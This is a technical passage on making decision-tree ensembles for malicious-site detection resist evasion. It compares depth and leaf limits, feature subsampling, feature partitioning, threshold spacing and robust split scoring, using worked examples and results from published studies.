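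| Setting | Accuracy | A's impurity share | A's permutation share | Cost with prices 1, 4, 4 | Cost with prices 4, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| Depth 2 | 88% | 92% | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| Depth 3 | 89.25% | 84% | 48% | 5 | 2 |
| Depth 3, minimum leaf 100 of 1,000 rows | 88% | 92% | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| Depth 3, minimum leaf 50 of 1,000 rows | 89.25% | 84% | 48% | 5 | 2 |

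Increasing tree depth from 1 to 2 lowers A's impurity share by eight points without changing any output. Increasing it from 2 to 3 lowers the impurity share by another eight points and halves A's permutation share. An auditor who looked only at the impurity share would think the two steps equally useful.

The smaller trees are as hard to evade as the one-feature rule. A depth limit may therefore improve security when the dominant feature is well protected, but only by making the model rely more on that feature.

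The effect of a minimum leaf size also depends on the number of training rows. With 10,000 rows, the leaf where B and C override A holds about 612 rows, so a minimum of 100 no longer blocks any split. If a team retrains every month on a growing log, its model could switch from one rule to the other without any change in settings. With 1,000 rows, the size of that leaf varies between samples by about plus or minus eight rows, so a minimum of 60 could produce either rule by chance. Setting the minimum as a percentage of the rows removes the dependence on sample size, but chance differences between samples could still change the rule.

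Ordinary tuning doesn't prevent this. A common method selects the simplest model whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best. On 1,000 validation rows, one standard error is about a percentage point, and the two rules differ in accuracy by 1.25 points. Even if both trees are fitted correctly, this method would choose the one-feature tree about 40% of the time.

Bagging doesn't restore the lost splits either. If every tree in a forest splits on A at the root and stops at depth 2, each tree gives the same prediction as A alone, whether it uses B or C at the second level. The forest's vote therefore gives that prediction too.

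Numeric features can make the problem worse. A is a yes-or-no feature, so the tree can split on it only once along any path. If A were the domain's age in days, the tree could use its second and third splits on age too, and a depth limit of 3 might leave no splits for B or C.

### Boosted trees can recover what a limit removes

In a boosted model, each tree fits the errors of the trees before it, so a later tree can use a feature that an earlier shallow tree omitted. Limiting depth therefore affects a boosted model differently from a forest.

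Suppose the model consists of depth-1 trees fitted with the logistic loss. Its raw score is then a sum of separate contributions from A, B and C. Given enough trees, these approach the log-odds of each feature being right:

A: ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99

B and C: ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 each

When B and C both contradict A, their combined 2.20 outweighs A's 1.99. The model has learned the majority rule, although no tree in it tests more than one feature.

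The number of trees matters when the trees are shallow. With XGBoost's default shrinkage and no penalties, A contributes 1.39 to the score after ten trees, while B and C together contribute 1.00, so the prediction still matches A. B and C overtake A for good only after a little more than 20 trees. A boosted model with depth-3 trees follows the majority rule from its first tree. A team that lowers the depth limit without adding trees could therefore create the dependence on A that it wanted to remove.

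The loss function can also affect whether B and C together override A. With squared error and classes coded as +1 and −1, the contributions approach 0.59 for A and 0.22 each for B and C. B and C together contribute less than A, so a model built from depth-1 trees predicts the class A indicates, however many trees it has. In this example, depth-2 trees approach the same limit, and only depth-3 trees produce the majority rule.

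The reason is that independent evidence adds up on the log-odds scale but not on the scale of +1 and −1. Panton and colleagues illustrate the general point with gemstone prices. A small red stone costs $100, a large red one $300, a small blue one $200 and a large blue one $600. In dollars, the effect of colour depends on size, so a model that adds up effects needs trees of depth 2. Blue always doubles the price and large always triples it, so on a logarithmic scale each adds a fixed amount and depth 1 is enough.

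Choosing a better scale doesn't always solve the problem. In another of their simulations, the outcome was the sum of three processes, each multiplying the effects of four coin flips. The average error was 2.94 with either 100 or 200 trees of depth 1, but 1.96 with 100 trees of depth 3. They also found that depth 3 helped when the data mixed two populations or lacked some of the relevant features. A fraud model may well face both conditions, so depth-1 trees are not a safe default.

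Depth 1 does make robustness easier to audit. Each feature contributes separately, so the auditor can find the worst change to each one and add up the effects. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, use this to compute exactly which rows have predictions that shifts of a given size cannot change, in time proportional to T log T for T trees. On a genetics dataset with 271,617 test rows, their method took 69 milliseconds for a model of 16 trees, compared with 6.5 minutes for a general solver. With depth-4 trees on the same data, the exact calculation took 32 minutes, but computing a close bound took 3.5 seconds.

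The separate contributions also make the effect of a priced attack easy to calculate. In the example, a site that all three features flag has a score of 1.99 + 1.10 + 1.10 = 4.19. Setting A to harmless lowers the score by twice A's contribution, to about 0.20, so the model still flags the site. Setting B and C to harmless instead lowers the score to −0.20, so the model no longer flags it.

Leaf limits also act differently in boosting when the library sets a minimum weight per leaf instead of a minimum row count, as XGBoost does with min_child_weight. In the first tree, every row has the same weight, so the limit works like a row count. Once the model's probabilities are close to their final values, the 251 rows where all three features indicate "malicious" have a combined weight of only 3.7. The 61 rows where B and C contradict A have a combined weight of 15, because their predicted probabilities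 are closer to 0.5. A minimum of 5 would then prevent the tree from splitting on C where A and B agree, but still allow the split that lets B and C overrule A. A minimum row count would instead rule out a leaf for the 61 rows before one for the 251.

### Depth and small shifts

Andriushchenko and Hein also provide the most detailed figures on depth. They trained boosted trees on eight two-class datasets, with features scaled from 0 to 1, and computed the robust error. This is the share of test rows that the model already gets wrong or can be made to get wrong by shifting each feature by up to a fixed amount. The table gives the percentages for ordinary training.

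| Dataset | Largest shift | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 98.5 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 84.7 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 54.5 | 44.8 | 55.2 | 83.1 |
| Genetics (cod-rna) | 0.025 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 41.6 | 49.0 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.3 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 90.7 | 92.6 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 99.9 | 100 | 89.6 | 95.1 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
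| Signs: speed limit 100 and roadworks | 0.03 | 9.9 | 13.4 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| Signs: speed limits 30 and 70 | 0.03 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 31.4 | 40.0 |

The best depth was usually 2 or 4. Depth 8 was never the best and was worse than depth 2 on six of the eight datasets, which is decent support for limiting depth. But depth 1 was best on only one dataset, and it was much worse than depth 2 on breast cancer and on the two speed limits, so making trees as small as possible was not a good strategy.

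The comparison is clearest on the diabetes data, where the robust error nearly doubled between depth 2 and depth 8 while the ordinary error fell only from 22.7% to 22.1%. A team looking only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the shallower trees. The selected models had 20, 18 and 27 trees at depths 2, 4 and 8, so the number of trees probably doesn't explain the difference.

On other datasets it might. Andriushchenko and Hein allowed up to 300 trees at depths 1 and 2, 150 at depth 4 and 75 at depth 8. For the two speed limits, the depth-2 model used all 300, the depth-4 model 148 and the depth-8 model 39. Because depth and the number of trees changed together, the results can't separate their effects.

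When the researchers instead trained the trees to resist such shifts, trees of depth 4 had a lower robust error than trees of depth 2 on all eight datasets, and depth 8 improved on depth 4 on three. On the ten-class digit and clothing datasets, the robust error kept falling as they raised the depth limit to 30. They conclude that the right depth depends on the dataset.

Training method also mattered far more than depth. For digits 2 and 6, the robust error at depth 2 was 100% with ordinary training and 4.8% with robust training. Increasing the depth to 8 lowered the robust model's error further, to 3.0%. No depth limit reduced the ordinary model's error by nearly as much as robust training did.

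Chen and colleagues reached a similar result on all ten digits. They varied the depth and number of trees in ordinary boosted models and attacked each one. At every depth and number of trees they tested, the ordinary models were much less robust than models trained with robust splits. With few trees, reducing the depth also lowered accuracy considerably. Their heading for this result, "Reducing Depth Does Not Improve Robustness", is stronger than the comparison supports. The comparison shows that shallow trees can't replace robust training, but a shallow ordinary model could still be somewhat more robust than a deep one, as the diabetes results suggest.

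Robust training sometimes needs deeper trees to stay accurate. Chen and colleagues used a depth of 8 instead of 6 for their robust breast-cancer model, and 6 instead of 4 for digits 2 and 6. A team that has already imposed a tight depth limit may have to relax it before this better remedy can work. Models with more trees were generally more robust on the digit and clothing images, but on some other datasets the ordinary models became less robust as trees were added.

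Shallow ordinary trees stay fragile partly because of where their thresholds lie. More than 80% of the pixels in the digit images are fully black or fully white. Andriushchenko and Hein found that ordinary trees of depth 4 placed almost all their thresholds close to one of these two values, so a tiny change in brightness can move a pixel across a threshold. A depth limit reduces the number of such thresholds but doesn't move the remaining ones away from the data.

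None of these tests measures dependence on one feature, because the attacker may shift every feature at once but each only slightly. A model can therefore do well on them while relying on very few features. All the models that Andriushchenko and Hein trained to tell 100 speed limit signs from roadworks signs relied mainly on a few pixels and ignored almost all of the image. The ordinary depth-4 model still had a robust error of only 6%, the lowest of any ordinary model in the table. They point out that moving the images by several pixels would ruin its performance.

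### Depth and large changes

Deeper trees did better in a test where the attacker had to make large changes. Pashamokhtari (2023), in *Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference*, trained forests to recognise nine kinds of smart-home device from 16 features of their network traffic. An attacker wanted to send a flood of packets through a device while the forest still took the traffic for normal. The thesis counts the ranges of feature values that would make this possible. For one type of flood, forests of 100 trees gave these results:

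| Depth limit | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to evade that the search found | 37 | 33 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The pattern was similar for a second type of flood. Raising the number of trees from 50 to 300 at a depth of 10 made almost no difference.

A short path through a tree leaves many features untested or without an upper limit. If no test on the path limits the number of outgoing packets, the attacker can send as many as they like and still reach the same leaf. Longer paths add conditions, which makes it harder for the attacker to satisfy the conditions from different trees at once.

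This fits with the diabetes results. Smaller trees divide the input space into larger regions. Small shifts don't change the prediction for a row well inside a large region, but the region also gives more room to an attacker who can make big changes. Buying an old domain is a big change, so results on small shifts don't reliably show how well a depth limit would protect against it.

The counts probably exaggerate the benefit of depth, though. The search went through the trees in a fixed order, skipped any tree where it found no compatible path, and never revised an earlier choice. Deeper trees produce more conflicts, so the search is more likely to miss an evasion. Rerunning it with the trees in a different order found new ones, so a count of zero at depth 20 doesn't prove that the forest is safe. The thesis also doesn't report accuracy at each depth, so some of the gain could have come with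 fewer correct classifications.

### What remains untested

None of these three studies isolates the effect of minimum leaf size. Andriushchenko and Hein kept the corresponding setting fixed within each group of datasets and varied only the depth. Chen and colleagues varied depth and the number of trees, as did Pashamokhtari.

Either setting can also hide the effect of the other. Some of the digit models that Andriushchenko and Hein trained had a depth limit of 30 and at least 100 rows in each leaf. A tree of depth 30 can have up to about a billion leaves, but a tree trained on n rows with at least 100 in each leaf can have no more than n/100. The leaf minimum, rather than the depth limit, probably kept those trees small. The researchers would have learned little by raising the depth limit further.

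These studies also don't measure how one feature's importance changes with depth. The claim that limits tend to strengthen a truly predictive feature in a single tree or forest is therefore inferred from how greedy training works and from the worked example. That is a good reason to doubt limiting depth or leaf size as a remedy, but a team should check the effect on its own model.

### How to run the experiment

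An ablation is an experiment that changes one part of a system and keeps the rest the same. Changing only the depth limit of boosted trees is not a fair ablation, because it also changes how much the model learns from each tree.

Panton and colleagues demonstrate this with 1,000 rows of ten coin flips, where the outcome is the number of heads plus noise. The features don't interact, so depth 1 should be enough. The table gives the average error at several learning rates.

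| Learning rate | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.095 | 0.932 | 0.854 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.829 | 0.816 |
| 0.3 | 0.789 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
| Best of six rates tried | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.816 |

Depth 1 performs best when each depth uses its own best rate. At the lowest rate, depth 3 looks much better, but only because the shallower models haven't finished learning. The differences in the last row are small and have no error bars, but the change in ranking is large enough to show that the rate needs to be tuned separately for each depth.

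An ablation for a dominant feature could run as follows:

1. Before training, fix the data split, the feature groups, the attacker's prices and the measures to report. Set a margin for accuracy, such as two percentage points below the best model.
2. Set the minimum leaf size to its lowest value and try depth limits such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. For boosted trees, tune the learning rate and the number of trees again at each depth. If the best number of trees is the largest one allowed, raise the maximum and repeat.
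3. Set the depth limit high and vary the minimum leaf size, for example from 0.1% to 10% of the training rows. Record how many leaves the trees have and how deep they grow, to see which setting actually limits them.
4. Train each version with at least ten random seeds. Compare the versions whose accuracy on held-out rows is within the margin, and list the others separately.
5. Choose test rows that all the compared models classify correctly. Run the sweep of the dominant feature and the search for the cheapest evasion on these rows.
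6. On the full set of held-out rows, shuffle the dominant group and record its permutation share and the share of outputs that change. Then blank and freeze the group, as in the test for accidental failure.

The accuracy margin matters because a poor model can look hard to attack. For example, a model that calls every site malicious can't be evaded. Testing every model on the same rows matters for a similar reason. A weak model may classify only the easy rows correctly, and those could be harder to push across the decision boundary. Allagan and colleagues took the same precaution.

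The importance share and the evasion cost need to appear together because a lower share does not always mean a higher cost. In the example, going from depth 2 to depth 3 halves A's permutation share, but it also makes the model easier to evade when A is hard to change. The team then has to choose between a model that better resists manipulation and one that holds up better if A fails.

If a larger minimum leaf size lowers the dominant feature's share on the training rows but hardly changes it on held-out rows, the trees were probably overfitting to that feature, and the team can keep the limit. If neither the share nor the evasion cost changes much across the whole range of settings, tree size is not the cause of the dependence, and the team should change something else.

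## Spreading the decision over several features

Smaller trees still split on the strongest feature first. Withholding that feature from some trees or splits is a more direct remedy, because the training algorithm then has to use others. In the three-feature example, this turns a forest that copies A into one that follows the majority rule, but only if the algorithm withholds A often enough.

### Withholding features at random

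Features can be subsampled per tree or per split. In per-tree subsampling, also called the random subspace method, the algorithm draws a random subset of the features before it grows each tree, and the tree can use only those. In per-split subsampling, which is Breiman's random input selection, it draws a new subset at every node.

Per-tree subsampling withholds a feature much more than per-split subsampling does. If the subset has 4 of 13 features, a given feature is absent from 69% of the trees. With per-split subsampling, it is absent from the candidates at 69% of the roots, but it can still be drawn at every node below. The chance that it is never a candidate on a path of six splits is (9/13)^6, or 11%. Per-tree subsampling is therefore the better choice for a team that wants many trees to work without the dominant feature. In XGBoost, colsample_bytree sets the per-tree subset and colsample_bynode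 sets the per-split subset.

The table shows what happens in the example when a large forest of depth-1 trees uses per-tree subsampling.

| Features offered to each tree | Trees that split on A | Accuracy | A's impurity share | A's permutation share | Malicious sites detected after attackers set A to harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 88% | 82% | 100% | 0% |
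| 1 | 33% | 89.25% | 54% | 48% | 56% |

With two features per tree, the pairs AB, AC and BC are equally common, and trees given AB or AC split on A. Two-thirds of the trees therefore predict from A alone and outvote the rest, so the forest makes the same decisions as before, although A's impurity share is 18 points lower. Growing these trees to depth 2 doesn't help, because neither B nor C alone can change the prediction A gives. With one feature per tree, A, B and C each determine a third of the votes, and the forest follows the majority rule.

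The forest also needs enough trees. With five trees and one random feature each, a single feature decides three or more of the votes 63% of the time. The forest's prediction then matches that feature, which may well be B. With 100 trees, a single feature decides a majority of the votes in fewer than one in a thousand forests.

Subsampling helps boosted trees too. If depth-1 trees have to use A, B and C in turn, B and C together outweigh A after the first three trees, by 0.51 to 0.46. Without that restriction, the same settings take a little more than 20 trees. A briefly outweighs them again each time its turn comes, so the team should stop training at the end of a full round.

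### Why tuning for accuracy may undo it

Forests with per-split subsampling often predict better than bagged trees, but not always. *Randomization as Regularization* (2019) attributes the gain to a kind of shrinkage that limits overfitting to particular features, much like the penalty in ridge or lasso regression. The gain is large when the data are noisy, but bagging becomes far more competitive when the signal is strong, and the review *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) reports that the advantage then disappears. Later theory supports the comparison with shrinkage. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) adds that subsampling may also reduce bias, though the evidence for greedy methods such as trees is still largely empirical.

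When one feature almost determines the outcome, tuning the subset size for accuracy may well lead to a large subset, which puts the dominant feature back at the root of most trees. The team should instead choose the subset size by accuracy under attack or failure, or fix it in advance.

The number of useless columns also matters. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) considers the effect of adding noise features while keeping the subset size the same. Each real feature is a candidate less often, and when it is one, it loses more often to a noise feature that looks good by chance. This second effect can be particularly large for weak features, so adding noise features could hurt B and C more than A.

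### Giving each tree its own features

Random subsets overlap, so one feature could by chance end up in a large share of the trees. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) prevent this in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* by using each feature in only one tree. If an attacker can change up to b features of a row, each by any amount, the algorithm randomly splits the features into 2b + 1 disjoint sets of about equal size and trains one tree on each set. The changed features lie in at most b of the sets, so at least b + 1 trees give the same answer as before.

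One partition might group the useful features badly, so the algorithm repeats the procedure for r rounds with new random sets and pools all the trees. The forest has r(2b + 1) trees, and each feature can appear in at most r of them.

An unaffected majority of trees does not guarantee a correct output, because some of the unaffected trees may be wrong to begin with. Let w be the number of trees that misclassify a row before the attack, and suppose the attacker changes k features. In the worst case, this turns another rk trees wrong. The vote stays correct if

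w + rk < r(2b + 1)/2

When the attacker uses the full budget, k equals b and the condition becomes w < r/2, so fewer than one tree in 4b + 2 may be wrong. That limit is one in six for b = 1 and one in 22 for b = 5. With a single round, no tree may be wrong.

Equivalently, the vote margin, which is the share of correct votes minus the share of wrong ones, must exceed 2k/(2b + 1). To survive one changed feature, a forest built for b = 1 needs a margin of more than 67 percentage points, whereas a forest built for b = 5 needs only 18. Preparing for more changes than the attacker can make therefore helps, as long as each of the eleven feature sets required for b = 5 can support a decent tree.

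In the example, b = 1 gives the sets {A}, {B} and {C}, and the vote is the majority rule. The guarantee covers the 49.5% of sites where all three trees are right. At every other site that the rule classifies correctly, exactly two features are right, so the attacker can change the result by reversing one of them. If the attacker can choose any feature at any site, accuracy under attack is 49.5% for the majority rule and zero for the one-feature rule.

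### What it costs when only one tree has the strong feature

Partitioning limits A to one vote in three, however accurate A is. In the example, the majority vote is still slightly more accurate than A alone. But if B and C were right only 60% of the time, the vote would be right for 78.2% of sites, almost ten points less than A alone. If they were right only half the time, it would be right for 69%.

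When A is right with probability a, and B and C each with probability q, the vote beats A only if

a < q²/(q² + (1 − q)²)

For a = 0.88, the weaker features have to be right at least 73% of the time, so B and C, at 75%, only just qualify.

Calzavara and colleagues include a check that discards a round of trees if its training accuracy is no better than always predicting the most common class. The forest with two coin tosses would pass this check, because 69% is better than 50%. A team should instead compare the partitioned forest with an ordinary one and decide how much accuracy it will give up.

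### Accuracy under attack

The journal version of the paper, by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2021) under the same title, compares partitioned forests with random subspace forests and ordinary random forests, each with about 300 trees. The researchers tuned each method separately for each attack budget, then tried every relevant change to up to one, two or three features of each test row. For spam, they stopped at two features because of the computation required. The table gives the percentage of rows that the models still classified correctly.

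| Dataset | Features changed | Partitioned forest | Random subspace | Ordinary forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (13 features) | 1 | 86.1 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| | 2 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 38.9 |
| | 3 | 61.1 | 44.4 | 0 |
| Breast cancer (30 features) | 1 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 87.7 |
| | 2 | 85.1 | 83.3 | 84.2 |
| | 3 | 81.6 | 65.8 | 61.4 |
| Spam (57 features) | 1 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 76.6 |
| | 2 | 78.2 | 73.6 | 44.9 |

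Under attack, the partitioned forests were never worse than the others, and with three changed features they were far better. Their loss of accuracy without an attack varied by dataset. In the two-feature comparison, they scored 88.9% on wine, against 100% for the ordinary forest, and 86.6% on spam, against 90.2%.

Some of these figures are weak evidence. The wine test set has about 36 rows, so the gap between 86.1% and 83.3% is a single row. Always predicting the most common class in the wine data would score about 73% regardless of the attack, which is higher than any of the three forests scored when the attacker changed three features.

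For someone worried about one dominant feature, the results with one changed feature matter most. In those results, plain random subspaces did as well as the partitioned forests on two datasets and worse by one test row on the third, probably because both methods put a given feature in a similar number of trees. Each random-subspace tree used 20% of the features, so a given feature appeared in about 60 of 300 trees, give or take seven. The partitioned forests that did best against one change on wine and spam had b = 2, which puts a given feature in at most 60 trees. Per-tree subsampling is a standard option in common software, so it is sensible to try first. Partitioning adds a guarantee, and an advantage when several features can change together.

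The best b was always larger than the number of features the attacker could change, which is consistent with the margin formula. On breast cancer, with 100 trees, increasing b from 1 to 5 raised accuracy from 46.5% to 86.8% when the attacker could change two features, and from 15.8% to 81.6% when the attacker could change three. With one feature changed, accuracy fell slightly, from 93.0% to 90.4%. Only 15 of the 30 features carried 90% of the importance in an ordinary forest, so at b = 5 there was little more than one important feature for each set.

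Calzavara and colleagues also give a fast check for any forest that decides by majority vote. For one row, the auditor counts how many of the correct trees test each feature on the row's path. Changing a feature can affect only those trees. If the k largest counts add up to fewer trees than the attacker needs to overturn the vote, no change to k features can succeed. (The full version counts trees that need a higher value separately from trees that need a lower one, since a single change can't both raise and lower a feature.) With three changed features on the breast cancer data, the check took about 3 milliseconds per row and showed that 80% of the rows were safe from such changes. Trying every attack took about an hour per row. For k = 1, the check also measures dominance directly, because it gives the number of votes that depend on the row's most used feature.

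### Keeping thresholds apart

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, let trees share a feature but require space between its thresholds. If the attacker can shift a feature by at most k, any two thresholds v and v′ on that feature in different trees must satisfy

|v − v′| > 2k

A row with the value x can reach only values from x − k to x + k. That interval is 2k wide, so it can't contain thresholds from two different trees. A forest that meets this condition is called a large-spread ensemble.

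The spacing makes it much easier to prove that a row is safe. In an ordinary ensemble, attacks on two trees may conflict. Suppose one tree splits a feature at 10 and another at 12, the row's value is 11, and the attacker can move it by 2. Going down to 10 changes the first tree's answer and going above 12 changes the second's, but no value does both. Exact verification has to work through such conflicts across all the trees, which makes it NP-complete. In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees use different features, so they can always be combined. The verifier finds the smallest successful attack on each tree, sorts them by size, and checks whether the attacker can combine enough of them to overturn the vote without exceeding the limit on changes. On a digit task with 101 trees, verifying the whole test set took 129 seconds. A leading tool for ordinary ensembles took 14,448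 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and left 190 images undecided.

Ordinary training doesn't produce such ensembles. In the forests that the researchers trained, any two trees broke the rule because the trees reused the same important features, often with the same thresholds. The researchers' algorithm therefore starts from an ordinary forest, adds its trees one at a time, and moves clashing thresholds apart by small random amounts.

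This does not stop a feature from dominating. If A were the domain's age and k were 5 days, a hundred trees could all split on age, at 20 days, 40 days, 60 days and so on. Someone who buys a ten-year-old domain crosses all of those thresholds at once. A yes-or-no feature can also dominate. If A is coded as −1 or +1 and k = 0.04, thresholds of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 are far enough apart, but all three separate the same two values.

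The large-spread condition can still change which features a model relies on. On a malware dataset, ordinary forests relied on a few numeric features according to permutation importance, while large-spread forests made more use of categorical and ordinal features, which small shifts rarely push across a threshold. With 101 trees and shifts of up to 0.015, the share of rows still classified correctly under attack rose from 78% to 88%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 98% to 88%. The greater use of categorical features would help an attacker who can switch a row to another category.

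*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) enforces the spacing in boosted trees during training. Once a tree has used a threshold on a feature, later trees may not split that feature at a threshold too close to it. Verification is harder for boosted trees because they add scores instead of votes, and a change that uses little of the attacker's budget may move the score only slightly. If the attacker can shift every feature by up to k, the verifier can still pick the worst reachable leaf in each tree and add up the effects, in time proportional to the size of the model. If the attacker has a total budget instead, the problem remains NP-hard. It resembles the knapsack problem, since each leaf has a value and uses part of the budget, and the attacker can take at most one leaf per tree. A standard method solves it quickly when the budget is a few features.

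If the attacker can change a few features by any amount, no spacing is wide enough, so the definition allows each feature in only one tree. This is a strict form of partitioning, and it was the most relevant test for a dominant feature. The table gives the percentage of rows that stayed correct. A range means the verifier ran out of time on some rows.

| Task | Model | 1 feature changed | 2 | 3 |
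|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | ordinary | 56–98 | 46–88 | 23–65 |
| | large-spread | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| T-shirts and dresses | ordinary | 94 | 90 | 86 |
| | large-spread | 96 | 90 | 85 |
| Web spam | ordinary | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| | large-spread | 91 | 86 | 79 |

The gain was large for the digits, but there was almost no gain for the clothes. On web spam, the large-spread model had an ordinary accuracy of 96%, compared with 99% for the ordinary model. The gain there is unknown because the verifier couldn't finish on the ordinary model. The rule also doesn't limit how much one tree can add to the total score, so a tree with A at its root could still determine most decisions.

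### Keeping other trees in reserve

All these methods combine several features in one model. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead examine keeping many models and switching when someone attacks the one in use. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given type that score within a small tolerance of the best, typically one to three percentage points of accuracy. The paper's main experiments use small single decision trees, not ensembles.

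They first show why one small model, the rule list, is fragile. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first one that applies gives the answer. If the first rule tests a single yes-or-no feature and answers "harmless", an attacker can set that feature so that the rule applies. That one change lets through every malicious site that a later rule used to catch. The theorem covers only rule lists. A fuller tree can test B and C on both sides of the root, as the majority rule's tree does.

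To test switching, the researchers attacked the best tree in each set and ran the altered rows through the others. Trees whose predictions on normal data differed most from the best tree's tended to stay the most accurate. Some disagreement is necessary because two models' error rates on the altered rows can differ by no more than the share of those rows on which the models disagree.

In the example, if attackers set A to harmless on every malicious site, switching from the one-feature rule to the majority rule raises detection from zero to 56.25%. The two rules disagree on only 12.25% of normal sites, so disagreement on normal data can greatly understate the value of a spare model. But the team can't find a model that ignores A and performs nearly as well, because no rule based on B and C alone is right more than 75% of the time. If every good model needs the dominant feature, every spare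 model shares this weakness to some degree.

Switching also requires somebody to notice the attack first, and an outsider can learn something about the training data from each tree they obtain. Hsu and colleagues built sets of trees from 100 training rows and gave up to 200 trees to a program that reconstructs the data. The reconstruction had fewer errors when the trees differed a lot than when they were similar, so outsiders can learn the most from the trees that are most useful as spares. This matters mainly for a team that publishes or shares its models, because outsiders have much less to work with when the spare trees stay on the team's own servers.

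### Even weights before trees

Spreading weight over features is an idea from linear models, where each feature has a visible weight. Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained classifiers to withstand the deletion of a few features, and Kolcz and Teo (2009) reweighted features to make spam filters more robust. Demontis and colleagues (2017) capped the weights of a linear Android malware detector, which directly limits how far one feature can move the score.

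A tree has no such weight to cap, since the effect of a feature depends on the other features in the row. Equal votes don't produce equal importance either. Each feature has one vote in the majority rule, yet A's permutation share is 48% because A is right more often, so shuffling it loses more accuracy. The experiments with random subspaces and partitions come closest to testing the idea in trees. They show that limiting how many trees use a feature can help against an attacker who changes a few features. They did not measure how even the importance scores were, so it remains unproven that a tree ensemble with more even scores is harder to evade, other things being equal.

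### When the other features fail together

Every guarantee in this section is based on the number of features changed, but an attacker can change several features with one action. If a domain's age and its registration date are in different sets, buying one old domain affects two of the three trees and can overturn the vote. This doesn't violate the guarantee for b = 1, which only covers changes to a single feature. The team should partition the feature groups from its audit instead of the individual columns, and let b be the number of attacker actions or data feed failures that could occur at once.

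Grouping may show that there are too few independent sources to spread the decision over. If copying a legitimate page sets both B and C to harmless, the example has only two independent sources, A and the page, and a guarantee against one action needs three.

With two sources, the team could still guard against missed detections by flagging a site if A indicates "malicious" or if B and C both do. Before any attack, this rule detects 94.75% of malicious sites. It still detects 56.25% if the attackers buy old domains, and 88% if they copy legitimate pages. However, it raises false alarms on 17.5% of harmless sites, compared with 10.75% under the majority rule.

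## Changing the split rule or the feature itself

Spreading a decision over several features only works if those features can't all fail or be faked together. Otherwise, the team has to deal with the dominant feature directly. The team can make the training algorithm allow for manipulation when it scores a split, or change the feature by removing it, making it harder to fake, checking it against a second source or limiting its effect to one direction.

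### Scoring a split by its worst case

Ordinary tree training scores a split with every row on the side of the threshold where the training data put it. Chen and colleagues instead compute the score after an attacker has moved rows across the threshold to do as much damage as possible. In their ten-point example, the best ordinary split is 80% accurate, but an attacker can reduce that to zero. A split on the other feature is only 70% accurate but keeps that accuracy under any permitted change, so the robust method selects it.

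For a threshold η and a largest shift ε, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Collect the rows whose value lies between η − ε and η + ε. This is the ambiguity set, and no other row can cross the threshold.
2. Find the division of these rows between the two branches that gives the worst score.
3. Repeat this for every feature and threshold, and choose the split whose worst score is best.

To see this in the three-feature example, suppose that A is the domain's age, split at 90 days. Of 100 sites, the older side has 44 harmless and 6 malicious, and the younger side has 6 harmless and 44 malicious. Suppose also that 36 of these sites lie within reach of the threshold: 14 harmless and 4 malicious on the older side, and 4 harmless and 14 malicious on the younger side.

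With Gini impurity, only the counts in each branch matter, so there are 19 × 19 = 361 divisions to compare. In a boosted tree, every row has its own derivatives, so it matters which rows go left or right, and 36 rows can be divided in about 69 billion ways. Chen and colleagues therefore check only four cases for boosted trees. The table applies those cases to the example, using Gini impurity for simplicity.

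| Case | Older side, harmless/malicious | Younger side, harmless/malicious | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No site moves | 44/6 | 6/44 | 0.211 |
| All 36 go to the younger side | 30/2 | 20/48 | 0.320 |
| All 36 go to the older side | 48/20 | 2/30 | 0.320 |
| All 36 swap sides | 34/16 | 16/34 | 0.435 |
| True worst case | 30/20 | 20/30 | 0.480 |

Ordinary training chooses A because its impurity (0.211) is lower than B's (0.375). If attackers can't change B, robust splitting chooses B instead, as it would if it used the true worst case. The shortcut can still pick the wrong split when two features have similar scores, because it may make a split look safer than it is.

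### What robust splitting costs

Chen and colleagues added this rule to XGBoost and attacked the ordinary and robust models. The table gives the average size of the changes that fooled each model, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.072 | 0.373 |
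| Clothing images | 90.3% | 90.3% | 0.049 | 0.156 |
| Breast cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.215 | 0.411 |
| Web spam | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Genetics (cod-rna) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.053 | 0.062 |

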